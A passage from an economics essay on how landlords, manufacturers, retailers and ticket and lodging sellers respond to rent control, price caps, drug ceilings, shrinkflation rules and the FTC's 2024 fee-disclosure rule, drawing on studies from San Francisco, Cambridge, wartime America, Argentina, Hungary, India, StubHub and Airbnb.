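| Rents of uncontrolled homes | 1 | 2 | 14 |

Among published studies, 11 of 13 find lower quality and two find no effect. This is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but the count gives scuffed paint the same weight as a collapsing roof and combines wartime freezes with mild limits on yearly increases. The size of the rent reduction also varies widely. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, the journal version of Kholodilin's review reports an average fall of 9.4% in controlled rents, far below the Cambridge discount.

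### Leaving the rental market in San Francisco

The strongest evidence on how landlords respond comes from an exemption in San Francisco's law. In 1979 the city exempted owner-occupied buildings with four or fewer apartments because it considered their "mom and pop" owners less driven by profit than corporate landlords. Larger businesses then bought such buildings and sold a small share in each to a resident, which kept the exemption. In November 1994 voters removed the exemption, but only for buildings from 1979 or earlier, because the original law had never covered newer ones. Two small buildings on the same street could then fall under different rules only because one was finished in 1978 and the other in 1981.

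Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used this accident to compare older and newer small buildings within the same postcode, before and after the vote. They matched the address histories of people who had lived in the city with records of sales, building permits and changes of ownership.

By the late 2000s, the number of renters in the newly controlled buildings had fallen by about 15% relative to the comparison group. The number living in flats still under control had fallen by about 25%, because owners had replaced or converted some buildings in ways that exempted them from rent control. A newly controlled building was 8 percentage points more likely to become a condominium or a tenancy in common, in which several owners share one property. Diamond and colleagues found that landlords converted buildings most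 often where it was most profitable. In areas where house prices rose quickly, the number of renters fell by 21%, compared with 11% elsewhere.

The newly controlled buildings also received 4.6% more permits for major alterations, because owners were renovating to leave the controlled market. The renovated buildings attracted residents whose incomes, estimated from their previous neighbourhoods, were at least 18% higher than those of residents in similar uncontrolled buildings. Maintenance studies that look only at the flats still under control miss the ones that owners upgraded and removed, so they can find neglect even while total spending on the buildings rises.

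Sitting tenants gained a good deal from the law. Five to ten years after the vote, they were 3.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be living at the same address, an increase of nearly a fifth over the comparison group's 18%. They were also 4.5 points more likely to be still living in San Francisco.

Control made some tenants less likely to stay, namely older tenants who had moved in recently and lived where prices rose fastest. Diamond and colleagues take this as a sign that landlords pushed them out or paid them to go. A landlord there can evict a tenant to move in herself or to withdraw the building from the rental market. She can also offer the tenant money to leave, which lets the tenant keep part of the value of the controlled rent.

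Diamond and colleagues estimate that the loss of rented homes raised rents across the city by 5.1%. Small buildings made up about 44% of the rental stock in 1990, so losing 15% of them would remove between 6% and 7% of the city's rented housing, which makes a rise of that size plausible. The estimate comes from a model rather than a comparison with a similar city. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Diamond and colleagues put the cost to tenants at $2.9 billion in present value, with 42% falling on people who moved to the city later and 58% on those already there. For residents at the time of the vote, the gains from rent control still exceeded their share of the cost.

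The study counts homes and people, so it doesn't show what share of the income lost to rent control owners recovered by converting their flats. Calculating that share would require the price of each converted flat, the cost of converting it and an estimate of what the owner would have earned by renting it out uncapped.

### What happens to the neighbours

Landlords' responses can also affect people who live near controlled buildings. From 1970 to 1994, Cambridge limited the rent of every rental property built in 1969 or earlier, according to Conversable Economist's *When Rent Control Ended in Cambridge, Mass* (2012). Landlords could not raise the rent to the market level between tenants, and the city tightly restricted conversions. The economists David Autor, Christopher Palmer and Parag Pathak studied how property values changed when the controls ended.

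A study of Cambridge described by Econlib (2014) measured each property's exposure to rent control by the share of homes within 0.2 miles that had been controlled. When control ended, uncontrolled homes surrounded by controlled ones gained the most value, as would be expected if control had held down the value of whole neighbourhoods. Cambridge's residential property appreciated by $7.8 billion between 1988 and 2005. The end of control accounted for about a quarter of that gain, mostly through homes that had never been controlled.

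Investment in buildings explained only a small part of the $7.8 billion rise in housing prices, so little of the rise can be attributed to years of neglected repairs. Changes in who lived in the neighbourhood, and in how attractive it was to richer newcomers, probably explain more. Because the rise also made housing more expensive, a good part of the owners' gain was a loss to anyone who still had to buy or rent there.

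### Key money and the choice of tenant

When many people want a flat at the capped rent, the landlord can ask for key money, a non-refundable payment that a tenant makes on moving in. Key money was illegal in New York in 1968. Gyourko and Linneman had no data on it, but write that landlords were thought to recoup some of their lost rent this way. Arnott and Shevyakhova point out that vacancy decontrol removes most of the reason for key money, because the landlord can openly ask for the market rent at the start of a tenancy.

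In *An Instructional Exercise in Price Controls*, Sanders and Weisman imagine a town where landlords let 50 flats at a price of 25 and tenants' surplus is 625. With a cap of 10, landlords offer only 20 flats. If these go to the tenants who value them most and quality stays at 20, tenants' surplus rises to 700. A fall in quality to 12.5 is enough to cancel that gain.

The gain also disappears if the flats go to the wrong people. At a price of 10, 80 people want one of the 20 flats. If a lottery decides, as Sanders and Weisman assume in another example, tenants' surplus is only 400, well below its level without a cap. Key money would direct the flats back to those who value them most, but the landlords would take most of the benefit. They could charge the equivalent of 30 per flat on top of the rent, which leaves tenants with a surplus of 100. Their revenue was 1,250 without the cap and is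 200 with it, so the extra 600 is a recovery share of 57%. (If landlords could count on such payments, they would offer more flats, and the market would drift back to where it began.)

Landlords choose their tenants, and they may not choose the people a cap is meant to help. Sims (2008), in *Rent Control Rationing, Community Composition, and Residential Segregation*, describes a trade-off in Cambridge between low rents, which might favour poor households, and selection by landlords, which probably does not. According to MassLandlords' *Rent Control Reform in Cambridge*, a 1991 city report found that controlled housing served some groups badly, including African Americans and families with children. The article also describes bribes and inside knowledge as ways to get a controlled flat, and notes that the mayor rented one for $421 a month. MassLandlords is a landlords' association with an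 interest in the issue, but the findings about who missed out come from the city's report.

### Furnished and seasonal lets

A landlord can also change only the contract, leaving the flat, the tenant and the repairs as they are. Germany's rent brake, in force since 2015, caps the starting rent of a new tenancy at 10% above the local reference rent in areas that the federal states have designated as short of housing. Lets for temporary use are exempt. Ordinary furnished lets are covered, but the landlord may add a surcharge for the furniture without stating it separately.

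If the reference rent is €1,000, the maximum is €1,100. When a landlord asks €1,400 for a furnished flat, the tenant cannot tell from the contract whether the furniture is worth the extra €300 a month or the landlord is breaking the law. The German parliament left these provisions unchanged when it extended the rent brake in 2025 to the end of 2029.

Catalonia began capping rents in 140 municipalities in March 2024, under a 2023 Spanish law. The cap applied to homes rented as a permanent residence, so landlords could avoid it by offering an eleven-month seasonal contract. The Catalan government issued a decree that spring to close the gap, but the regional parliament refused to ratify it. In December 2025 the parliament passed a law that applies the cap according to the purpose of the let, so seasonal lets for work or study are now capped but holiday lets are not. A landlord who wants to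 avoid the cap now has to misstate why the tenant is there, which is riskier than choosing a different form of contract.

A rise in seasonal or furnished lets does not by itself show displacement. Cities with rising rents also tend to attract students and workers on short contracts, who want furnished flats for a few months. Part of the higher rent on such a flat pays for the furniture. If the sofa, beds and kitchen in the German example cost the landlord €200 a month, only €100 of the €300 is recovered rent. Europe has had less research on rent caps than North America. Turner and Malpezzi (2003), in *A review of empirical evidence on the costs and benefits*, found surprisingly few European studies of rent control.

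### Security of tenure and housing codes

Defenders of rent control value it largely as insurance. A family with a school, a job and friends in one neighbourhood loses a lot if the rent jumps, and no private company sells insurance against that. The San Francisco study supports them. Rent control made white tenants 2.8 percentage points more likely to remain in the city, Black tenants 10.7 points and Hispanic tenants 10.1 points. These estimates are rough, since the researchers inferred race from names and addresses and had few Black tenants in the sample, but the difference between white tenants and the other two groups is large.

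Diamond and colleagues accept that tenants need this insurance and propose that the government provide it directly. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and landlords would have no reason to convert their buildings. Advocates of rent control can reply that it already reaches people whom other programmes do not. *The Truth About Rent Control*, a paper by the advocacy group PolicyLink, reports that 37% of low-income households in New York City live in rent-regulated apartments, nearly three times as many as in public housing and subsidised rentals combined. The figure does not show how many of those households would have found something affordable without regulation.

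Defenders also argue that the most damaging evidence comes from laws few people would now propose. USC's *Rent Matters* (2018) points out that later systems usually let rents rise within limits and often lift those limits when a tenant leaves. It finds little sign that they reduce new construction, which makes sense because a new building has no earlier rent to hold down. It accepts, however, that they may lead landlords to cut maintenance, convert flats to condominiums or evict tenants by moving in themselves.

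Housing codes can maintain quality if violating them costs landlords more than making repairs. In the appliance example, the landlord under a cap of $1,400 earns nothing by spending the $2,000. If the city cut the rent by $34 a month for as long as the old appliances stayed, keeping them would cost her $2,040 over five years, so she would replace them. The city would need to carry out inspections, and tenants would need to feel safe complaining. A code combined with a very low rent gives her another reason to sell, so a city that enforces repairs strictly may also have to restrict conversions, as Cambridge did.

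### The blocked vote in Massachusetts

Massachusetts came close to voting on a fairly strict new rent control system in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *Mass. Supreme Judicial Court strikes rent control question on the ballot*, reports that the proposal would have overturned the statewide ban of 1994 and limited yearly rent increases to 5% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever was lower. Landlords would not have been able to reset the rent to the market level when a tenant left.

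The state's highest court removed the question from the ballot on 23 June because the measure would have exempted housing in religious facilities. The court ruled that this exemption made the measure "impermissibly" related to religion, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *SJC knocks rent control off ballot in November, citing religious element* (2026). A member of the Easthampton Tenants Union said the group's members were very angry (Schofield and Ferland, *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure*, 2026). A new petition could leave out the exemption.

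The rest of the design would have discouraged maintenance more than San Francisco's. Because the rent could not have risen between tenancies, a landlord could not have recovered the cost of doing up an empty flat from the next tenant unless another rule allowed it. Controlled rents would also have fallen in real terms whenever inflation exceeded 5%. In a year of 8% inflation, a rent could have risen by only 5%, a real fall of about 2.8%. Later increases could at best have matched inflation, so the landlord could not have made up that loss while the flat stayed under control.

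## Price controls on food and household goods: smaller packs and new varieties

A food manufacturer can respond to a price cap faster than a landlord can, because it can change a recipe or a wrapper in weeks. It also usually sells several versions of a product, and the cap may cover only one. Its response depends largely on what the government checks. American officials in the Second World War concentrated on prices and had trouble with quality and product range. Argentine officials later monitored stocks as well, and manufacturers launched new varieties.

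### American shops in the Second World War

The Office of Price Administration set ceilings on American consumer prices during World War II, and in April 1943 President Roosevelt's "hold-the-line" order froze most of them. Candy makers shrank their bars and switched to cheaper ingredients, according to Rockoff's *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (2016). Meat sellers added fat to hamburger. Packers also filled sausages with soybeans, potatoes or cracker meal, and shops sold steaks with extra bone, according to Michigan Public's *Price Controls, Black Markets, And Skimpflation* (2022). Some sellers charged the ceiling price of a top-grade cut for a low-grade one.

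Rockoff thinks the controllers' biggest problem may have been "forced uptrading". Manufacturers of goods as different as clothing and steel stopped making their cheap lines, which sold in bulk at a small profit per item, and made more of their expensive ones. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 plain shirts that sell for $1 at a profit of 5 cents each, and 100 better shirts that sell for $2 at a profit of 40 cents each. It earns $90. If it drops the plain shirts and uses the cloth and labour to make 500 more of the better ones, it earns $240 without breaking any ceiling. It could not sell 600 of them at $2 in normal times, but under the controls shirts are scarce, and many people who wanted a plain one will pay $2 rather than go without. Low-income families complained that they had to buy goods they did not want and had not needed to buy before the war.

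Officials could respond to a fall in quality by setting a product standard, such as a minimum share of lean meat in hamburger. But someone has to check that sellers meet every standard, so, as Rockoff notes, the agency that controls prices tends to become bigger and more intrusive. Separate ceilings for each grade of beef gave butchers a reason to pass off low-grade meat as high-grade. The agency also planned to require grade labels on canned fruit and vegetables, but gave up in 1943 after canners and members of Congress objected.

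Rationing dealt with the shortage directly by requiring stamps as well as money for meat, sugar, coffee, shoes and some other goods. At its peak, it covered slightly more than 20% of the consumer price index at prewar prices, according to *World War II* (1984), a chapter in Rockoff's history of American controls. Sellers needed stamps to match what they sold, so they could not easily divert goods to the black market. Shoppers could count on a share, which gave them less reason to pay a bribe or accept a tied purchase like the unwanted rye flour of the First World War.

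The system also shifted meat toward poorer Americans. Michigan Public reports one calculation that the poorest third of earners ate about 17% more meat during the war, while the rest ate about 4% less. Plentiful jobs explain some of this, but without rationing the extra meat might well have gone to people with more money or better contacts.

Britain had less evasion than the United States. Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, attribute this mainly to the British government's closer control of the economy. It controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products at each stage and spent relatively more on enforcement. A manufacturer allowed to make only a few products has little scope for forced uptrading, though its customers lose much of their choice.

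In the United States, price controls on meat lapsed in the summer of 1946, and meat prices doubled. When Congress and President Truman restored the controls, ranchers and other producers held back supplies, partly to hurt the Democrats in the coming elections and partly because they expected to earn more by waiting for the controls to end. By September, meat production was more than 80% lower than a year earlier. A quality standard could not have prevented this, because producers can refuse to sell even when both quality and price are regulated.

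### How much prices really rose

The official price index missed some of these changes, and this mattered to workers as well as shoppers. In July 1942 the federal board that settled wage disputes limited wage increases to 15%, based on the rise in the index since January 1941. It kept that limit even after the index had risen 23%.

In a history of the index, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes how its price collectors tried to count hidden increases. When a box of corn flakes shrank from 8 ounces to 6 at the same price, the Bureau recorded a one-third increase in the price of 8 ounces.

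Dropped lines were harder to handle. If shops had sold both the cheap and the expensive line, the Bureau compared the price of the remaining line with the earlier average of the two. If the expensive line arrived only after the cheap one was dropped, the Bureau counted the full difference in price. In the shirt example, the first method gives a rise from $1.50 to $2, or 33%, and the second gives a rise from $1 to $2, or 100%. A family that had bought only plain shirts would pay twice as much in either case.

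Trade unions thought the index missed far more. Their representatives put the rise in the cost of living between January 1941 and December 1943 at 43.5%, while the index rose 23.5%. Much of the disagreement arose because the unions wanted to count wartime changes in how people lived as well as changes in prices. A committee of experts under the economist Wesley Mitchell concluded that falling quality had made the index at most 3% or 4% too low. The chairman of a presidential committee put the total understatement at 3.5% to 4.5%, which also allowed for the index's omission of small cities.

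In 1978 Rockoff made further adjustments for things the Mitchell committee had not corrected. He estimated that the index understated consumer prices by 4.8% to 7.3% in June 1946, just before the controls lapsed. He thought the true error was, if anything, larger, and that evasion was probably worse among goods outside the index. In 1987 he and Mills used economy-wide data instead of correcting the prices of individual goods, and found that a broader official price index was 4.9% too low in 1944. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz put the error for that year at 7.7%.

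All of these estimates are small compared with the inflation that followed, which exceeded 20% in 1947, after the controls had ended. Manufacturers and shops therefore seem to have recovered only part of what the ceilings cost them. The comparison is rough, because some of the postwar rise came from new demand and some was earlier hidden inflation that the index had missed until then.

### New varieties in Argentina

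Argentina controlled the prices of selected supermarket products at various times between 2007 and 2015. In *Targeted Price Controls on Supermarket Products*, Aparicio and Cavallo (2021) used software to collect the online prices of controlled and uncontrolled goods every day. This let them see when a product went out of stock, when a new one appeared and what happened to prices after a control ended.

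The controls had only a small effect on inflation, and the effect reversed as soon as the government lifted them. Controlled goods remained consistently available, although textbooks predict shortages. Manufacturers compensated by introducing new varieties at higher prices, which widened the range of prices within narrow product categories.

Enforcement of the controls helps to explain this. The government checked both prices and stocks, and shoppers could use a phone app to look up the official price and report a shop that broke the rules. An empty shelf was therefore as easy to detect as an excessive price. Shrinking or diluting a listed product would also have been risky, because shoppers knew exactly which item they were looking for. But a manufacturer could still launch a slightly different product that was not on the list, which in Arbital's terms was the nearest unblocked strategy.

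Suppose a manufacturer would sell 1,000 bottles of shampoo at 120 pesos, and the government caps that product at 100. If sales stay the same, revenue falls from 120,000 to 100,000 pesos. The manufacturer then launches a version with added aloe at 140 pesos, and 300 buyers switch to it. Revenue rises to 112,000 pesos, which recovers 12,000 of the 20,000 lost, a recovery share of 60%. The original shampoo is still on the shelf at 100 pesos, so a shopper checking prices with the app has no violation to report.

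The 700 people who keep buying the original save 20 pesos each. Whether the other 300 have lost anything depends on why they switched. Some may like aloe enough to pay for it, while others may have picked up the new bottle because the shop put it on a better shelf. Online prices are not enough to determine this, because they show what shops offered but not how much people bought. Aparicio and Cavallo's data show that firms introduced more expensive varieties but, without quantities, do not give a recovery share.

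New varieties can also make a control look more successful than it is. A price index based on the original shampoo shows 100 pesos and leaves out the 300 buyers who now pay 140. The American index had a similar weakness before the war, because the Bureau left out any price difference when one article replaced another of about the same grade.

### Price caps and margin limits in Hungary

In February 2022 Hungary capped the prices of a few basic foods, including sugar, flour, cooking oil, milk and some cuts of pork and chicken, at their October 2021 level. It later added eggs and potatoes, then lifted the caps in the summer of 2023. An analyst at the bank ING, quoted in Trade Magazin's *This is what macroeconomic analysts think*, said that several capped products quickly ran short and that retailers tried to make up for the lost profit with other goods.

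Hungary's central bank argued in a December 2022 report that the caps were adding to inflation. According to a summary by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions, the bank reasoned that retailers had plenty of uncapped food whose prices they could raise, since the capped foods made up 2.4% of the consumer basket and all food made up 20%.

Given these shares, if the capped foods would have cost 30% more without the caps, retailers would lose revenue equal to about 0.7% of the consumer basket. They could recover all of it by raising the price of other food by about 4%, if shoppers kept buying the same amounts. But that would only return the total food bill to what it would have been without the caps. For the caps to raise food inflation overall, retailers would have to recover more than they lost, or the caps would have to raise prices in some other way.

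Hungary had the highest food inflation in the European Union from August 2022 to September 2023, according to *Factors underlying domestic food inflation*, a presentation by its central bank, the MNB. In December 2022 its food inflation was 22.9 percentage points higher than in Czechia, Poland and Slovakia. An effect of around 4% on uncapped food could explain only a small part of that gap, so most of it probably had other causes.

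Retailers' market power may be one of them. Portfolio's *How effective are price controls?* (2025) reports on a study of Hungarian pork prices from 2017 to 2023. Retailers passed on increases in farm prices quickly but passed on decreases slowly and incompletely. The researchers attribute this partly to weak competition among processors and retailers. Five of the seven years came before the caps, so the study is only weak evidence about their effects.

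In 2025 the government turned to limiting retailers' margins. From March, large shops could add no more than 10% to what they paid for a list of basic foods, and in May a second set of limits extended the policy to household goods. According to *Confirming the obvious* (Racz, 2025), the limits affected about 8.5% of the consumer basket. They were due to expire at the end of August, but that month the prime minister announced that they would continue.

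A margin limit allows the shelf price to follow costs. A shop does not have to sell at a loss when its suppliers charge more, so it has less reason to leave the shelf empty than under a fixed price. However, it also has less reason to bargain with suppliers. Under a 10 percent limit, a shop that buys a product for 1,000 forints can sell it for 1,100. If the supplier raises the price to 1,200, the shop can charge 1,320, and its margin on each sale rises from 100 forints to 120.

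UniCredit analysts noticed larger price increases in April 2025 among products outside the limits, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary's CPI falls to 4.2% in April*. But uncapped prices would rise faster than capped ones even if retailers did not respond to the limits by raising them, because the limits hold capped prices down.

### Drug ceilings in India

In 2013 India set price ceilings on drugs from its list of essential medicines. Dean (2023), in *Who Benefits from Pharmaceutical Price Controls?*, studied the effects by comparing changes in controlled markets with changes elsewhere. Most Indian patients pay for medicine themselves, and they cannot be sure that a cheap generic drug works as well as an expensive one. Manufacturers therefore sell even off-patent drugs under brand names, and the price of the same drug can vary widely between brands.

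The government set each ceiling by averaging the prices pharmacists paid for all brands with at least 1% of the market, then adding 16% for the pharmacist. Suppose pharmacists pay 40, 60 and 110 rupees for three brands. The average is 70, so a patient may pay at most about 81. Only the most expensive brand has to cut its price to pharmacists, from 110 rupees to 70, so it now costs them 30 rupees more than the cheapest brand instead of 70. Some patients who had settled for a cheaper brand will switch to the one they trust.

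Dean's results fit this pattern. Prices fell for the controlled drugs and for competing products, and the ceilings shifted market share towards high-quality products. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, the capped monopolist cut quality.

The ceilings also made low-priced firms more likely to leave the market, and sales of controlled drugs fell where the controls were stronger. Quality-conscious buyers gained most, while most of the harm fell on poor and rural buyers, who already had limited access to medicines. In the example, a patient who can afford the 40-rupee brand but not the 70-rupee one is worse off if the maker of the cheap brand closes, even though the average price has fallen.

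Dean's theoretical model assumes that manufacturers do not change the quality of their drugs in response to a ceiling, partly because a firm that also sells drugs without ceilings would risk its reputation in those markets. This reasoning is less convincing for a small local firm with little reputation to lose. During the study period, generics launched more than four years after the original drug did not need tests showing that the body absorbed them in the same way, so a decline in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

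The ceilings also left some close substitutes uncontrolled. For example, they could apply to the 250 mg and 500 mg doses of the antibiotic amoxicillin but not to the commonly used 125 mg dose. Pharmacists resisted too, because the rules cut their usual markup from 20% to 16%. Many reportedly insisted on 20%, and at least some manufacturers agreed.

### Smaller packs without a cap

Shrinkflation can happen without a price cap, because shoppers can overlook a smaller pack much as they can overlook a fee. Çakır and Balagtas (2014) found that ice cream buyers in Chicago were about four times as responsive to the price of a tub as to its size.

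Suppose a company sells 1,000 500 g tubs of ice cream at $5 each, and the ice cream in each tub costs it $3. It makes $2,000. It can raise its price per gram by 11% by charging more or by shrinking the tub. If it raises the price to $5.56, and each 1% increase loses 2% of its sales, it sells 778 tubs and makes about $1,988. If it keeps the price at $5 and shrinks the tub to 450 g, and buyers are only a quarter as sensitive to size as to price, it sells 950 tubs that cost $2.70 each and makes $2,185.

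Between these two options, the company would choose the smaller tub with or without a price cap. The wartime candy bar is a clearer case of displacement, because its makers faced rising costs and could not legally charge more.

Several governments now require shops to point out shrunken packs. Since July 2024, French supermarkets larger than 400 square metres have had to display a sign for two months beside any product that has shrunk while its price per unit has risen. Hungary began requiring warning signs in January 2024, according to Eurofound. Companies can still choose both price and size under these rules, which are meant only to make a smaller pack as noticeable to buyers as a higher price.

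Warning signs may miss most of the shrinkage if it comes mainly from new products, as in the UMass data. A new product has no earlier size to put on a sign, so a company can avoid the warning by changing the recipe and name along with the weight.

Unit prices, such as the price per kilogram, also let shoppers compare a new pack with everything else on the shelf, but not with the larger pack it replaced. EU law generally requires shops to display unit prices, while in the United States the rules vary by state.

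## Ticket and lodging fees and the FTC's 2024 rule

Comparison shopping, rather than a legal cap, held down the headline price of most American concert tickets, hotel rooms and holiday lets. People sort search results by price, so a seller who includes every fee in the headline price drops down the list. Some Airbnb hosts say they set a low nightly rate to compete in the search results and make up the difference with a cleaning fee, according to SFGate. Hotels did the same with "resort fees" and ticket sites with service fees. Some ticket buyers saw the price almost double by the last page, according to *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, wrote the rule to stop such surprises.

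This is the same drip pricing that the computer-parts retailers on Pricewatch used for their shipping charges. An honest competitor could in principle stop it by advertising a total price, but doing so isn't always profitable.

### Why an honest rival may not win

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson offered an explanation in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). A shrouded attribute is a feature of an offer that some buyers overlook, such as the price of hotel parking.

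Suppose a room costs a hotel $100 to provide, and parking costs it nothing. The hotel charges $40 to park. Half the guests overlook the charge and pay it. The other half know about it, leave the car at home and take a $10 taxi. The hotel earns an average of $20 per guest from parking, so competition pushes the room rate down to $80. Now a rival offers a room with free parking for $100 and spends money telling everyone what the first hotel charges to park. The guests who had overlooked the charge learn that they can book the $80 room and take the taxi, for $90 in all, so the rival gains no customers from what it spent.

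Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, class a ticket site's service fee as a surcharge and not an add-on because even well-informed buyers have no cheap way to avoid it. A seller that shows the full price upfront ought therefore to have a better chance of winning those buyers over. The ticket resale site StubHub began showing full prices in January 2014 but stopped after about twenty months.

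### The StubHub experiment

Before it changed back, StubHub ran an experiment from 19 to 31 August 2015. It randomly assigned half of its American visitors to see ticket prices without fees until checkout, while the other half saw the full price from the start. The fee was about 15% of the listed price, plus any delivery charge. Several million people took part, and the total price of any given ticket was the same for both groups.

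| Outcome | Late fees compared with upfront fees |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +20.6% |
| Share of visitors who bought | +14.1% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Price per seat bought | +5.7% |
| Seats per buyer | −2.3% |

Earlier research had found that people buy more when they don't notice a fee. The new finding was that they also choose more expensive items. A fan who wants to spend about $100 would choose a ticket listed at $87 if she took the fee into account. If she overlooks it, she picks one listed at $100 and learns at checkout that it costs $115. She may still buy it because she has grown attached to the seat or doesn't want to start again. Buyers in the late-fee group were more likely to buy seats in rows A to D, nearest the stage.

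Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to these more expensive choices. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also attracted people who would not otherwise have bought anything. Such buyers tend to choose cheap tickets, which lowers the average ticket price.

The browsing records show that many people didn't expect the fee. Visitors who first saw it on the final page were 19% more likely to click on a ticket than those who saw it earlier, but only 18.5% of those who reached that page went on to buy, compared with 33.4% in the other group. Showing the fee late raised sales because the extra clicks at the start outweighed the extra departures at the end.

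Experience with the site weakened the effect only a little. Showing fees late still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited at least ten times before. Buyers who saw fees late were also slightly less likely to abandon StubHub over the following year. Blake and colleagues are cautious about this result because a first purchase also teaches people whether the site is reliable.

A German cinema got a different result when it hid the surcharge for 3D films until checkout. Customers started more purchases but also abandoned more, and the two effects cancelled out. The results may differ because it is harder to reconsider on StubHub. A cinema-goer has one film in mind and only has to decide whether to buy the ticket, while a StubHub buyer who wants a cheaper seat has to go back through a long list and add the fee to each price. StubHub visitors who saw the fee late did go back to look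 at other tickets more often.

StubHub had run an earlier test in 2012, when it normally showed fees only late in the purchase. It showed full prices upfront for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches. With so few matches, this estimate is much less precise than the one from the larger 2015 experiment, and some fans may have switched to a match that looked cheaper. But both tests found an effect in the same direction, so the 2015 result probably does not depend on what visitors were used to.

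After the 2015 experiment, StubHub began showing fees only at checkout across the whole site. Sellers responded by listing more seats in good rows, which buyers were now more willing to choose.

On these figures, a site that switched from showing fees late to showing full prices upfront would lose about 17% of its revenue per visitor. But Ticketmaster and StubHub's other competitors were still showing their fees late, so some of the buyers StubHub lost may have gone to a site whose tickets only looked cheaper. A law that applied to every site would prevent this, so the industry as a whole would probably lose less than 17%.

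### What the FTC rule requires

The FTC announced its rule on ticket and lodging fees in December 2024, and it took effect on 12 May 2025 as Part 464 of Title 16 of the federal regulations. A business that advertises any price for a live-event ticket or short-term lodging must show the all-in price, which includes every mandatory fee. It must also make that price more prominent than any other, except the final amount due.

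Suppose a hotel charges $150 for a room, a $40 resort fee, $27 in taxes and $30 for optional parking. It must lead with a price of $190, the room plus the resort fee. It can disclose the taxes later, as long as it does so before the guest agrees to pay. Ticket sellers can do the same with shipping. The hotel also may not misdescribe a fee, for example by calling its own charge a tax.

The rule does not ban or limit any fee. The hotel can keep the resort fee at $40, raise it to $60 or fold it into the room rate, as long as it advertises the right total. It can also start charging for something that used to be included, such as a late checkout, since the total does not have to include optional extras. The $40 parking charge in the Gabaix and Laibson example would be just as easy to overlook under the FTC rule as before.

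The missing taxes can also be a problem for AI agents that shop on someone's behalf. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops work for these agents, points out that a page can comply by stating that tax will be added at checkout. An agent with a fixed budget still cannot tell from that page whether it can afford the purchase.

The FTC's 2023 proposal covered every industry and drew more than 60,000 comments. The final rule covers only tickets and lodging, the two industries whose pricing the agency had studied in particular. In other industries, the agency must challenge deceptive fees case by case under its general power to act against deception.

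By April 2026, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia had gone further than the FTC by passing all-in price rules that cover most consumer purchases, and Connecticut's were due to start in July, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). New York City proposed its own rule for all industries that summer (Kelley Drye, *"Junk Fees" Summer 2026 Roundup*, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026), a research group, opposes the city's draft. It accepts that hiding mandatory charges can harm consumers and that the city may police it, but argues that this version would cost businesses and consumers far more than the transparency is worth.

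The FTC justified its rule largely by the time it would save consumers. It estimated that they would spend up to 53 million fewer hours a year searching for the real price, a saving worth more than $11 billion over ten years. This works out at about 12 minutes a year for each American adult, valued at roughly $21 an hour. The StubHub experiment suggests that the estimate omits an important effect of hidden fees, which lead some people to buy a more expensive seat than they wanted or a seat they would not otherwise have bought. The FTC discussed such distorted purchases but did not quantify them.

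Mahoney estimates in *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions* that a New York City hotel rule closely modelled on the FTC's will save residents and visitors $46.4 million to $67.4 million a year.

### How hosts and hotels responded

Websites changed their displays quickly. Airbnb had let American users switch to total prices since December 2022. In July 2024 it made total prices the default for Californians because a new state law, SB 478, required it, Skift (2024) reports. It extended the default to searches worldwide in April 2025, shortly before the FTC rule took effect, according to Fortune (2025). Consumers' Checkbook's *New Federal Rule Bans Hidden Fees for Hotels and Tickets for Concerts* later checked the sites of big hotel chains, rental platforms and ticket sellers, and all of them gave total prices for the sample bookings.

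Sellers can comply with a display rule without lowering what customers pay. SB 478 "does not change what price a business can charge", according to the California Attorney General's *SB 478*. Consumer Watchdog warned Californians that a $149 hotel room that suddenly appears at $20 to $50 more may cost the same as it did the day before.

The best evidence on how sellers adjust their prices comes from London. In January 2019, under pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices it showed to users in the European Union, to which Britain still belonged. Users elsewhere still saw only the nightly rate. *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2026) tracks London listings through 2018 and 2019.

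About 27% of the listings never charged a cleaning fee. Their hosts tended to be less professional. They changed their prices less often, took fewer bookings and more often let a private room than a whole home. Tran and colleagues suspected that many of these hosts had been comparing their nightly rate with their neighbours' and ignoring the neighbours' fees.

Suppose one host charges £100 a night with no cleaning fee, while a neighbour with a similar flat charges £90 a night plus a £60 cleaning fee. For a three-night stay, the neighbour's flat costs £110 a night. The first host initially thinks her flat is £10 a night more expensive. Once the new display shows her that it is £10 cheaper, she can raise her price by several pounds and still undercut the neighbour.

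The researchers calculated this change in apparent affordability for every listing and compared the top quarter with the rest. After January 2019, prices in the top quarter immediately rose by about £7.80 more than prices in the rest, or 6% to 7% of the average price. The researchers found no such rise among "Superhosts", Airbnb's label for experienced and highly rated hosts, or in New York, where Airbnb still hid the fees. Both results fit the idea that inexperienced hosts had misread the competition.

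The relative change in cleaning fees was much smaller. Cleaning fees rose by about £2 at listings with few EU guests and by about £1.30 at listings with many, a relative drop of about £0.65, or 1% to 1.5%, for hosts with many EU guests. An earlier version of the study, *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, put the relative drop at 2% to 4%. Many guests from outside the EU still saw the old display, so hosts had less reason to cut their fees than they would under a rule that covered everyone.

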